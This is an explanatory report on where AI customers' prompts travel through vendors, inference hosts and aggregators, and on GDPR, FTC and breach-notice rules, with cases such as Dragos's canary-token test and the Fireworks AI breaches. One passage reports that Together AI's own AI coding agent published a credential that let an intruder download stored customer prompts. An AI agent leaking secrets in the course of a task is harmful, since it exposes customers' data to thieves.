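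A vendor's silence can also have innocent explanations. The vendor may have trained its own model, or it may run an open-weight model on rented servers, in which case the only subprocessor to name is the cloud host. It may buy a model through a cloud company and list that company without mentioning AI. Many suppliers also list their subprocessors on a separate web page, so a review of the agreement alone would miss them.

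Barber told VentureBeat that he was "very confident" the gaps were real because the researchers had looked at products and connections as well as contracts, which is a reason to take the finding seriously. But a connection to an AI company shows only that a feature exists, and customers' personal data may never pass through it. *Privacy and AI Trends Report 2026* (Lovett, 2026), DataGrail's own press release, is more careful than much of the coverage. Its headline finding is that 63.6% of AI vendors "may not be disclosing" subprocessors.

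DataGrail also has an interest in the result, because it sells software that automates vendor assessment and its report concludes that legal review alone is no longer enough. Barber called scepticism on this point fair, but said DataGrail doesn't sell a service for keeping agreements up to date.

In an independent count, the security company UpGuard searched 147 published subprocessor pages for the names of AI suppliers. It found OpenAI on 36% of them, Google's Gemini or Vertex services on 10% and Anthropic on 9%. Some pages probably name more than one, so 36% to 55% name at least one of the three and 45% to 64% name none. The 64% figure is close to DataGrail's number, but UpGuard didn't check whether the companies behind those pages used AI at all, and it left out Microsoft's AI services, so its count neither confirms nor contradicts DataGrail's.

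Lawyers' experience suggests that the problem is common. *What Privacy Leaders Are Saying About AI* (Phippen, 2026), a summary of a DataGrail webinar, quotes Anna Westfelt, who leads the data privacy group at the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, calling subprocessor lists "often inaccurate and out of date". Westfelt added that a vendor may list every AI tool it has contracted for and still not know which ones its employees give company data to. The 63.6% is best read as the share of vendors whose documents leave the question open. We don't know how many of them send customers' data to an unnamed AI company.

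Vendors sometimes omit subprocessors because they don't know about them. In *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts*, LaCasse reports Barber's view that vendors "quite likely" don't know how much subprocessing their partners do, and that engineers now release features faster than lawyers can update documents. Vincent Rezzouk-Hammachi, a partner at Bird & Bird, told LaCasse that an incomplete list could expose the vendor to GDPR enforcement before its customer, provided the customer had checked the vendor properly at the start. He also warned that missing names make it harder to answer people who ask to see or delete their data.

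Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2023 that, under the court judgment on recipients' names, a controller that doesn't know the names may give only categories, such as "IT providers". They feared that this would happen often in long chains. The EDPB's 2024 opinion leaves controllers much less room to use ignorance as an excuse.

### One subprocessor list, read closely

PostgresAI's *3rd-party data subprocessors and service providers* is a real example of the list the clinic should get from its developer. PostgresAI, which sells software for people who run databases, gives each supplier's name, country and purpose. Three of the entries show how much a customer can learn from a single line.

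PostgresAI's entry for Microsoft Azure, in the USA, lists "access to LLM such as DeepSeek", with the models deployed only in US locations. Microsoft runs the model and DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, receives nothing, which addresses a worry customers might have about their data going to China. The words "such as" leave unclear which other models PostgresAI uses through Azure.

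The entry for OpenAI lists its GPT models and its speech recogniser, Whisper. PostgresAI sends customer data to OpenAI only if the customer has explicitly approved it. A customer who hasn't approved it can therefore rule out OpenAI as a recipient of its data, which it couldn't do if the entry gave only the company's name.

pgMustard, which analyses how a database carries out its queries, comes with a similar condition: it receives data only if the customer switches it on. Its countries are "UK, Finland". Perhaps the company is in one and its servers are in the other, but PostgresAI doesn't explain this or name anyone who runs servers for pgMustard.

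PostgresAI's list is better than many, but its entries lack the address and contact person that the EDPB expects a controller to have, and they omit how long each supplier keeps data. PostgresAI promises to edit the list if anything changes, but a customer with no other arrangement for notice would have to keep rereading the page and comparing it with an old copy.

None of these entries covers the second tier. A customer who wants to know which subprocessors Microsoft or OpenAI use has to find those companies' own lists, then the lists of the companies on those, until a company doesn't publish one. AWS publishes one, for example, but a large supplier's list covers many services and customers, so the search produces a growing collection of companies that might handle the data, with no way to tell which of them do. Cursor marks the suppliers that see customers' code, and it would help a great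 deal if companies further down the chain did the same.

Asking the vendor is simpler than searching. Elena Maran, founder of Alethesis AI, advised companies through LaCasse to make vendors state whether they use subprocessors and what technology is involved. The clinic could ask its developer which model writes the notes, who runs it, on whose servers, and whether any of this can change without notice. A developer that can't say who runs the model hasn't restricted its aggregator's choice of hosts, which is useful to know.

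### A few companies in most chains

If the same few firms turned up in most chains, a customer could learn a lot by checking only those. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) measures how far this is true. The researchers started with 36 model providers and ran automated Google searches for news of each one's deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then read more than 13,000 documents and recorded which organisations had dealings with which, covering about 9,700 organisations. The researchers tried to check 50 of the recorded relationships by hand. Of these, 45 were right in every detail, one had the wrong status, and four could not be checked.

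For established ties between companies, they calculated the share held by the most connected tenth and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every company's share. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally sized companies that would produce the same concentration.

| Type of relationship | Companies | Share held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
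|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Computing power and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Anthropic were the most connected overall. These figures reflect publicity as well as dependence. Every search began with one of the 36 providers, which favours them and their partners. The method also counts a relationship again in each month that somebody reports it, and Microsoft and OpenAI appeared together in 48 months. However, Cen and colleagues expect that shares of revenue would be even more concentrated, because their method gives small and large deals the same weight.

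They also conclude that concentration is rising. The top tenth's share has risen since the end of 2023, but so has the equivalent number of equal companies, which by their definition means a more even spread. The rise in concentration is therefore less certain than the concentration itself.

Concentration makes a chain easier to trace because the same companies keep appearing. A hospital group with fifty software suppliers may find that most of them depend on the same few cloud companies and model providers, so it can examine those thoroughly once and reuse the results. It still has to find out which of them each supplier uses, and that has become harder to guess. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues wrote that OpenAI ran exclusively on Microsoft's cloud. By 2026, the records that Cen and colleagues collected showed OpenAI also serving its models through Google Cloud. The suppliers they ranked furthest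 up the chain included newer computing companies such as Crusoe and IREN.

Market concentration does little to help the clinic identify the firms in the middle of its chain. The notes developer, the aggregator and the inference host may all be small firms that get little news coverage, and a dataset built from public announcements would probably miss the contracts between them.

Reliance on a few large providers also weakens a customer's bargaining position, even when the customer knows who they are. Cobbe and colleagues argue that an application developer may depend on one provider for its whole product, while the provider would hardly notice losing one developer. Large providers can therefore reserve the right to change or withdraw a service, and a clinic that traced its patients' transcripts to a major cloud company would have little chance of negotiating different terms. Cobbe and colleagues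 want accountability rules to focus particularly on the few companies on which so many chains depend, and name Amazon, Microsoft and Google first.

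## Do promises not to train on or keep data hold past the first supplier?

Even if the clinic knows every company in its chain, it still depends on what each one does with the transcripts it receives. Suppliers that sell AI to businesses usually promise not to train models on customers' data, and many also offer not to keep it. In November 2026, researchers published a large experiment on what happens to prompts further down the chain. They found that thieves, resellers and an AI lab's automated systems had been reading prompts, including some that customers had marked ZDR (zero data retention).

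### What the promises cover

A promise not to train on data rules out one use of it. Since March 2023, OpenAI's policy has been not to train on what customers send through its programming interface (API) unless they opt in. Consumer terms can differ from business terms, even at the same company. In 2025 Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats, and said it would keep their chats for up to five years if they agreed. Its business terms did not change. A doctor who pastes a consultation into a personal account therefore loses the protection the clinic's supplier negotiated.

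A supplier can also keep a promise not to train on customers' prompts while its staff and tools use them to test software or find faults. A developer who wants to rule this out needs a clause that lets the supplier use the prompts only to provide the service. For personal data, Article 28 of the GDPR already requires something close to that.

Many suppliers keep prompts and responses for a while to look for abuse. Some misuse becomes visible only over many requests, for instance when somebody asks for the steps of a cyberattack one at a time, and a supplier that keeps nothing can't look back. In 2025 OpenAI kept these logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic could keep text flagged as breaking its usage policy for up to two years, and the scores from its safety filters for up to seven. Privacy and safety duties conflict here, because a thief or a court can get hold of the same logs that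 help a supplier catch misuse.

Zero data retention (ZDR) removes most of these logs, with exceptions. OpenAI's 2025 rules limited ZDR to customers it had approved and still allowed it to keep images that its scanners flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic kept the results of its safety filters even for ZDR customers. Features that must store data, such as saving a customer's files for later questions, either fall outside the promise or stop working. Suppliers also usually reserve the right to keep whatever the law requires.

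A developer that uses an aggregator has to convey its data preferences to hosts it may not have chosen. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes OpenRouter's settings for this. Turning off training in the account settings excludes hosts that train on data, but not hosts that keep it. Changing "data collection" from its default, "allow", to "deny" excludes hosts that may store data. A request can also require ZDR, and OpenRouter then sends it only to endpoints with that status, each of which is one host's entry point for one model. These settings select hosts by their policies, but can't control what a host does with a prompt after receiving it.

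### When a court overrides a deletion promise

The exception for legal requirements mattered a great deal in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they infringed its copyright by training on its articles. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their work, and feared that OpenAI was routinely deleting that evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge at the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

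OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June. The order covered the free and paid consumer plans, the plan for small teams, and API customers without a ZDR agreement. If the clinic's developer had been using OpenAI on ordinary API terms and had promised the clinic that all copies would be gone after 30 days, it would have broken that promise because of a lawsuit it had no part in.

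OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, and the company went back to its usual deletion schedule. It still had to keep the logs it had saved between April and September. In November 2025, Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

Customers with ZDR agreements were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. A promise not to store data is therefore stronger than a promise to delete it soon, but it still has limits. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to preserve and hand over data about users' requests that its servers held only briefly in memory. Inference hosts also hold prompts in memory while they answer them, so a litigant could ask a court for a similar order.

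An order like Wang's could also leave an American host unable to obey both the court and its contract with a clinic in Dublin. The exceptions in Article 28(3) cover only the law of the EU and its member states, so an American court order doesn't excuse a processor that departs from the clinic's instructions. Under Article 48, a foreign court's demand for personal data is generally enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. The Commission's transfer clauses partly allow for this conflict. If local law forbids deletion, the company that received the data must keep protecting it and may use it only as far as that law requires.

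### Two million prompts with bait in them

The publishers' lawsuit was public, so customers could find out that OpenAI was keeping their data. A host that quietly keeps prompts or loses them to a thief is much harder to detect. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a search for such leaks with canary tokens, which are fake secrets that alert their owner when somebody uses them. HD Moore created the widely used security-testing tool Metasploit and is now chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial security company.

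From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web link and other bait, such as a password, a reference to a private code repository, or an access key for Amazon's cloud that opened only an empty account. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team used each secret once, in one prompt to one company, and controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it. When someone opened a link or tried a key, the team therefore knew which prompt it came from.

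The bait revealed intruders at three hosts, none of which had known about them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the thief took every request the team sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys. Some of those keys came from requests the host had rejected before any model ran, so the thief was copying traffic as it arrived. Within hours the thief was testing some of the keys, searching the accounts for files and passwords, and trying to create new users to keep access. Someone working from a single rented server also used secrets from two of the hosts, so one attacker was probably inside both.

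The hosts were processing real customers' requests alongside the bait, and the thieves almost certainly copied those too.

*Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches were marked ZDR. We can't tell from the theft alone whether those hosts had stored the requests despite their promise or the thief copied them as they passed through. Moore said of the breaches that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". That is true of requests the thief copies as they arrive. But a thief can take a month of consultations in an afternoon from a host that keeps 30 days of logs, so really storing nothing still limits the loss to what passes through while the thief is there.

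Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace for AI services, resellers offer to run models, and each request goes to the cheapest. Some sellers set very low prices, switched on logging and read whatever came in. Those the team traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, tried by hand to log in with passwords from two prompts, then tried several of the Amazon keys.

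One of those keys had reached the marketplace through a different routing service, which was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. The service has since told Dragos that it stopped. A developer who carefully read the service's contract and subprocessor list might still not have known that a stranger in France could receive their prompts. The Hacker News reports that the team traced about 2,000 request paths and found several hundred systems it could not identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens (fragments of words) to every prompt.

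The most extensive leak involved a Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name. The lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts the team sent to its models between July and October. For requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds, so the markings gave no visible protection.

Prompts sent to American hosts that resell the lab's models triggered the same link-opening system. Many customers choose open-weight models for privacy, because the host normally runs them without sending data to the maker. If a clinic's host forwards requests to the maker, the maker becomes part of the clinic's chain, but the doctor sees the same kind of note either way.

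An AI maker can be a hidden link of this kind. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese AI companies. Anthropic had alleged in September 2026 that both were routing sensitive user data to its Claude models.

### What an opened link proves

The experiment gives strong evidence that a person or program read a particular prompt, because the secrets appeared in only one place and nobody could plausibly have guessed them. It gives much weaker evidence about what happened next. A program can open a link it finds in a prompt without any model learning from the text, so the Chinese lab's two-thirds figure does not measure how often the lab trained on prompts.

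송 (2026) reports in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, an article on the Korean news site Wikitree, that test links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the team sent them. Some system had therefore kept at least the link for that long, although a host needs a prompt only until it has answered.

In another case the delay was 24 days. Somebody posted a secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, and The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted it was reading a cached copy of the full prompt. That is likely but not certain, because the person could have found the link in a log that contained only links.

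A large American provider was still visiting one link more than two months after a single request to its search service. Search services commonly save web addresses to revisit them. We can't tell whether the provider broke a promise without knowing what it had promised about its search service.

The absence of an alarm proves very little, because a company could copy every prompt into a training set without ever opening a link or trying a key, which is what sets off an alarm. The leaks that Moore found are therefore a minimum. We also can't infer from them what share of all hosts leak, since the count of three depends on which services the team tested and how many prompts each one received.

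A secret also doesn't necessarily show which company leaked it. Moore's team knew which company it had sent each prompt to, but that company might have passed the prompt on to another before anyone read it. The rejected requests in the October breach were unusually informative because they showed that the thief was at the point where requests entered the host's systems.

A transcript from the clinic contains no bait, so if a thief copied it, or a reseller read it out of curiosity, the clinic would probably find out only if somebody else's bait exposed the same leak. Dragos advises developers to add canary tokens to their own requests, which would give the clinic's developer some warning.

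### How the companies replied

Dragos published its findings on 19 November. Three days later, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts, taken zero-data-retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, and notified every customer who might be affected. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter's own systems. The researchers had flagged some of the 125 endpoints, but OpenRouter included others as a precaution, so 125 is not the number of endpoints that broke a promise.

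OpenRouter has not named the three hosts it removed. Cornelißen points out that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether they are the three that the thieves broke into. Customers who relied on a removed host would want to know whether OpenRouter dropped it because it was the victim of a theft or because it broke its own policy.

OpenRouter is adapting the researchers' method to run such tests continuously, and is checking network paths for hosts that forward requests to others. An endpoint that lost ZDR status needs "appropriate assurances and validation" to get it back. These steps are sensible, but they suggest that OpenRouter had no comparable test of its own before November. The clinic's developer could have asked for ZDR on every request and still been relying on OpenRouter's summary of what the hosts had promised.

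On 26 November Reuters identified the Chinese lab as MiniMax, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026). MiniMax had published its own explanation two days earlier. According to anoni.net's summary, a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ZDR ones, stored them in security logs and opened some of them automatically. MiniMax said it had switched this off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the recorded links. It found no sign in the requests it checked that outsiders had received prompts or responses, apart from the opening of links.

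This plausibly explains most of the traffic. Companies automatically open links to check for malicious sites, which would produce many visits without anyone reading the prompts.

Checking links for malicious software explains some of the other findings less well. The Hacker News reports that a program on another company's cloud later tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, and did so only for this lab's models. A malware check wouldn't obviously require that. The Feishu episode, if it involved MiniMax, would mean that people as well as programs had access to the logged links.

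Even if MiniMax's account is complete, it describes a breach of ZDR as most customers would understand it. A link in a prompt is part of the prompt, so a company that stores links from ZDR requests is storing customers' data, whatever its reason. A private link can be the most sensitive part of a prompt, because anyone who has it may be able to open the document. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, took the cautious view and told its customers to treat sensitive information they had sent to MiniMax as exposed, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

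Novita, an inference host, reported a different fault, a routing error that had sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service. It warned that third parties might have read or stored the contents. Cornelißen notes that Novita gave no dates. The developer would have chosen Novita, and perhaps checked its terms, while MiniMax handled the text under terms the developer had never seen.

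Together AI's leak came from data it had stored itself. Its *Security event* (2026) disclosed that the leak affected some of the prompts that customers had sent to its service in June and July. According to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), the company had collected samples of prompts to three models, mainly on four days, for routine software testing, and kept them in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents, working on a public software project, then published a credential that opened the repository. An intruder used the credential to download the samples, which included five of the researchers' decoys.

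Together AI says it was authorised to collect the samples for testing. If so, it may have broken no promise about training or storage, but collecting the samples made the leak possible. Cornelißen reports that Together AI has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts, so that default is partly a result of the incident. Together AI has also tightened its rules for coding agents.

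Zero data retention (ZDR) would have helped in Together AI's case, since there would have been no samples to steal. It would not have helped against a thief who copies requests as they arrive, as in the October breach. It also would not have helped in the breach disclosed by Phala, another host, where an intruder could read requests on a server during processing.

### When a supplier uses the data for itself

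Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that decides for itself what the data are for becomes a controller. This rule also applies to an inference host that secretly trains a model on the clinic's transcripts.

The host would then have all of a controller's duties. It would need its own legal ground for the training and, because the transcripts are health data, one of the GDPR's narrow exceptions for sensitive information, such as the patients' explicit consent. It would also have to tell the patients about the training and answer their requests to see or delete their data. A host that doesn't know who the patients are could hardly do any of this, so its training would almost certainly be unlawful. The maximum fine would also rise, from €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching a processor's duties under Article 28 to €20 million or 4% for processing without a legal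 ground, whichever is higher in each case.

The clinic's own position improves. In a 2023 case about a Lithuanian Covid app, the EU's Court of Justice held that a regulator can fine a controller for processing its processor carries out on its behalf, but not for processing the processor carries out for its own purposes. The clinic would still answer for its own failures, such as never having checked the developer's guarantees. The developer stays liable to the clinic under Article 28(4) if the host fails to meet its duties. So the regulator would pursue the host, and the clinic would claim against the developer. Patients could claim against the host directly if they could identify it.

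The marketplace sellers are an easy case, because a seller who reads other people's prompts to look for passwords has plainly chosen the purpose of the processing. If the prompts included a medical consultation, the GDPR would make a seller in France a controller of the patient's data.

Together AI's samples are a harder case. Testing helps a host run its service, which favours treating it as part of the processor's job, but it also helps the host improve a product it sells to other customers. Like the ICO, the French data protection regulator, CNIL, allows such reuse only with the controller's agreement. Its 2022 guidance also requires that agreement to be in writing, and the controller must first check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Such an agreement would probably mean little in a long chain. The clinic is the controller, but the aggregator or the developer accepts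 the host's terms, and neither can decide for the clinic that testing a host's software is compatible with a patient's care.

MiniMax's link-opening falls somewhere between the two. The GDPR requires processors to keep data secure, and MiniMax could argue that scanning links was part of that duty. A customer could reply that opening a private link from somebody's prompt protects MiniMax more than the customer. The label matters less than it seems, because Article 82 also makes a processor liable for damage it causes by acting against the controller's lawful instructions. If the instruction not to store anything reached MiniMax, it would be liable for any damage caused by ignoring it. Whether the instruction did reach MiniMax depends on each contract along the way, and a reseller or a faulty router may never have passed it on.

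### Broken promises in the United States

American law treats the same conduct mainly as deception. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces it, considers a broken privacy promise deceptive. In January 2024, FTC staff warned "model-as-a-service" companies, which host models and sell access to them, that they must keep their promises about customers' data wherever they make them, including in marketing. A company can also deceive customers by leaving out a fact that would matter to them, such as that it trains on their data.

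The FTC had already acted against companies over broken promises to delete data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that it would delete the pictures of anyone who deactivated their account, but it kept them indefinitely. It also used some users' photos to develop face recognition. Under a settlement announced in January 2021, the company had to delete the photos and the face-recognition models it had built with users' data. Deleting the models is a stronger remedy than deleting only the data, which would let a company erase the evidence of a broken promise and keep what it had gained. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the government accused it of keeping children's voice recordings from Alexa, its voice assistant, for years and failing to honour parents' deletion requests.

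Those cases concerned what a company did itself. The closest parallel to the clinic's chain is the case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that promised to keep users' health information private and then shared it with Facebook and other companies for advertising. Its 2023 settlement required it to pay $7.8 million and to tell those companies to delete the data. The order could not require the companies themselves to delete it, because they were not parties to the case. The FTC's remedies can therefore weaken past the first company, much as contracts do.

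The FTC is also of limited help to an individual customer. A clinic can't sue under Section 5 and depends on the agency to take up its complaint. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement unless the conduct also breaks a more specific rule or an existing order, and Everalbum paid no fine. The FTC would also have to establish that a company had trained a model on the customer's data before it could order the model deleted, and a fetched link doesn't prove that.

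## Who must tell whom when a distant supplier is breached?

Three inference hosts didn't know for weeks or months that thieves were in their systems, so they couldn't report the breaches. When a supplier does discover a breach, each company in the chain usually has to notify the next one under their contract until the news reaches someone who can tell the patients.

### When the 72 hours start

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a processor that becomes aware of a personal data breach must tell the controller "without undue delay". The controller must then tell its regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware itself, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The report must cover what happened, roughly how many people and records are involved, the likely consequences and what the controller is doing about them, and the details can be sent in stages. If the risk to people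 is high, as it would be with stolen medical consultations, Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected too. The clinic in Dublin would therefore report to Ireland's Data Protection Commission and write to its patients, while the companies below it in the chain would only have to make sure the clinic is told.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing companies 96 hours to report a breach and requiring a report only when the risk is high. The deadline was still 72 hours a year later, when *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) advised companies affected by the Fireworks AI breaches described below.

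The EDPB's guidelines on breach notification treat a controller as aware once its processor has told it. Suppose someone breaks into the inference host. The host's contract gives it 72 hours to tell the aggregator, the aggregator has 72 hours to tell the developer (OpenRouter's standard term), and the developer has promised to tell the clinic within 48. If every company uses all its time, the news travels like this:

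| Event | Hours since the host found out |
|---|---|
| Host tells aggregator | 72 |
| Aggregator tells developer | 144 |
| Developer tells clinic, and the clinic's 72 hours start | 192 |
| Clinic's deadline for telling the regulator | 264 |

The clinic's time limit for reporting the breach starts after eight days, and the regulator may not hear about it for eleven. If the break-in happened at the cloud host and its contract also allowed 72 hours to give notice, both periods would be three days longer.

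These are the longest delays the contracts allow, and they are counted from when the host notices the break-in, which may be months after it happened. The GDPR's requirement to notify "without undue delay" applies whatever deadline the contract sets. A host that waited three days despite having clear evidence could break the GDPR while keeping to its contract, but the clinic would struggle to show this because it can't see when the host found out.

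A 24-hour deadline at each link would cut the eight days to three, but direct notice to the controller would help more. The Commission's clauses for transfers between processors require the company receiving the data to notify the company that sent it and, "where appropriate and feasible", the controller. Direct notice is rarely feasible here because the host doesn't know that the clinic exists.

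A slow supplier doesn't always excuse the controller. In December 2020 the Irish regulator fined Twitter's Irish company €450,000 over a bug that had made some users' private tweets public. Twitter's American parent, which acted as the Irish company's processor, had recognised by 3 January 2019 that the bug might be a reportable breach. Because staff missed a step in the procedure, the Irish company's data protection officer didn't hear until 7 January. The company reported the breach the next day, well within 72 hours of when its officer heard. The regulator decided that the company should have known by 3 January, because it was responsible for having a procedure that worked. A regulator would probably take into account that a clinic has far less influence over an inference host than Twitter's Irish company had over its own parent. It might be less forgiving if the clinic had never agreed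 a deadline with its developer.

### American notice laws

Every American state has its own breach notification law. Under most of them, much as under the GDPR, the business that owns the data must tell the people affected, and a supplier that only holds the data must tell the owner. California requires the supplier to do so immediately after discovering the breach. Since January 2026, California has also given the owner 30 days to tell residents, or longer if the owner needs more time to determine the scope of the breach. Many states also require a report to the attorney general, and the public often learns from these reports how many people were affected.

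The state laws generally apply to a name combined with a specific item, such as a driver's licence number or bank details, so they often don't cover leaked chats or source code.

Health records come under HIPAA, which allows much more time. Each company must tell the one above it without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach, so three links could take 180 days before an American clinic's own 60 days began. If a supplier is legally the clinic's agent, though, the clinic's time runs from the supplier's discovery.

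### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, the inference host, had two security incidents in October 2026. The notices that followed show how these rules work when several customers depend on one supplier. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) takes many of the dates from the companies' own statements.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds someone misusing its internal credentials and starts containment |
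| 7 October | An intruder uses Fireworks' credentials to reach Uber's data |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber, which cuts its data connections to Fireworks |
| 23 October | Attackers breach an outside cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' research machines |
| 24 October | Attackers reach Fireworks' development machines through that provider and run their own program there |
| 29 October | An attacker puts a tampered extension on Cursor's marketplace |
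| 30 October | Cursor publishes a security notice and starts contacting users |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion about access to a small dataset |
| 6–8 November | Fireworks tells Notion that customers' data may be involved, then confirms which data |
| 9 November | Notion writes to affected customers; Fireworks notifies its customers and publishes a fuller account |
| 10 November | Uber files notices with state attorneys general |

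Fireworks attributes the October activity to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to AI models, a trade known as LLMjacking. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google's security researchers have seen LLMjacking cost a victim more than $100,000 in a day. The thieves mainly want tokens and passwords, and an inference host holds many of these for its customers.

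In its first bulletin, Fireworks reported that an intruder had accessed the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Those settings included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. At that point, Fireworks had no evidence of access to customers' datasets, models or inference traffic. On 9 November, after an investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks, it reported that the intruder had also accessed billing information for some customers and, for a smaller group, datasets and incomplete model weights.

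Reports differ on which breach led to the theft of the datasets. A Bloomberg report, reprinted as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), links the theft to the early October breach, while Cornelißen links it to the one on 24 October. David points out that none of the companies has confirmed that a single intrusion caused what happened to Uber, Cursor and Notion.

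### Uber

People who sign up to drive for Uber upload a photograph of their licence to prove who they are. Uber had created a cloud storage area where Fireworks could work on this data, and the intruder copied licence images from it along with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber has not explained why a company that runs AI models needed the images. My guess is that Fireworks' models may have been reading the licences, because the stolen data included details extracted from the images.

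Fireworks found the misuse on 6 October and warned Uber three days later. That would comply with a 72-hour clause, but the theft took place on 7 October. A warning on the evening of 6 October might have let Uber close the account in time. When the stolen item is a key to somebody else's system, a warning can prevent a loss as well as report one. Notification deadlines are written as though their purpose were to report losses, and 72 hours is far too long a deadline for preventing them.

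Uber's investigation concluded on 13 October that the intruder had accessed its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026). Uber filed its state notices on 10 November, 28 days after that finding and 32 days after Fireworks' warning. Under a 30-day rule like California's, the filing would be on time if the clock started at the finding but two days late if it started at the warning, although the extra time for establishing the scope may cover the delay. By 13 November Uber had begun notifying drivers.

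The first published totals were far too low. On 15 November, *Uber drivers’ licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack* (Stan, 2026) reported 7,870 people, the sum of filings in Massachusetts, South Carolina and Rhode Island. But a Texas filing dated 13 November already gave a national figure of 149,346, according to *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (Lazzaroni, 2026). *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) reports the same figure, which is the latest total and includes 2,999 people in Iowa.

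The drivers had no contract with Fireworks, so the duty to tell them fell to Uber. According to Lilly, Uber's Iowa notice describes an unauthorised party using a third-party service provider's credentials. TechCrunch identified the provider as Fireworks. Uber confirmed this but referred further questions to Fireworks, which did not answer TechCrunch's specific questions. A driver who wanted to know why an AI company had a copy of their licence would have got no answer from either company. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) reports that one former driver has since sued Fireworks alone, though who should compensate the drivers is a separate question.

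### Notion

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to sort users' AI chats into categories for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use AI. The stolen data included chat transcripts that Notion had stored for Insights.

Fireworks first contacted Notion on 2 November about a small dataset, which Notion took to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day and had its data there deleted. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customers' data might be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed the final set. Notion wrote to the owners of affected workspaces on 9 November, 16 days after the intrusion into Fireworks' development machines. Notion says under 1% of its workspaces were affected.

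The transcripts weren't labelled with their author or workspace, but the text itself could still contain identifying or sensitive details, such as a patient's name or a password. Notion was evidently able to match the transcripts to its own records, because it gave workspace owners a list of affected members and the number of items for each.

A European company that uses Notion is normally the controller for the personal data its staff put there, so its 72 hours to report to the regulator started when Notion's message arrived on 9 November and ended on 12 November. In that time it had to find out whose data the chats contained and how serious the loss was. Cornelißen observes that Notion's two notices did not discuss reports to regulators. He also cites Hacker News users who said that Notion had not automatically told workspace members, leaving that to the workspace owners. The people mentioned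 in the chats were one step further removed from Notion than the members.

Notion and Fireworks describe the storage differently. Notion says Fireworks had promised by contract to retain no data, and that the investigation showed Fireworks had kept data from the endpoints Notion used. Fireworks doesn't address Notion in its update, but maintains that its inference service keeps no data by default and that the breach did not affect that service.

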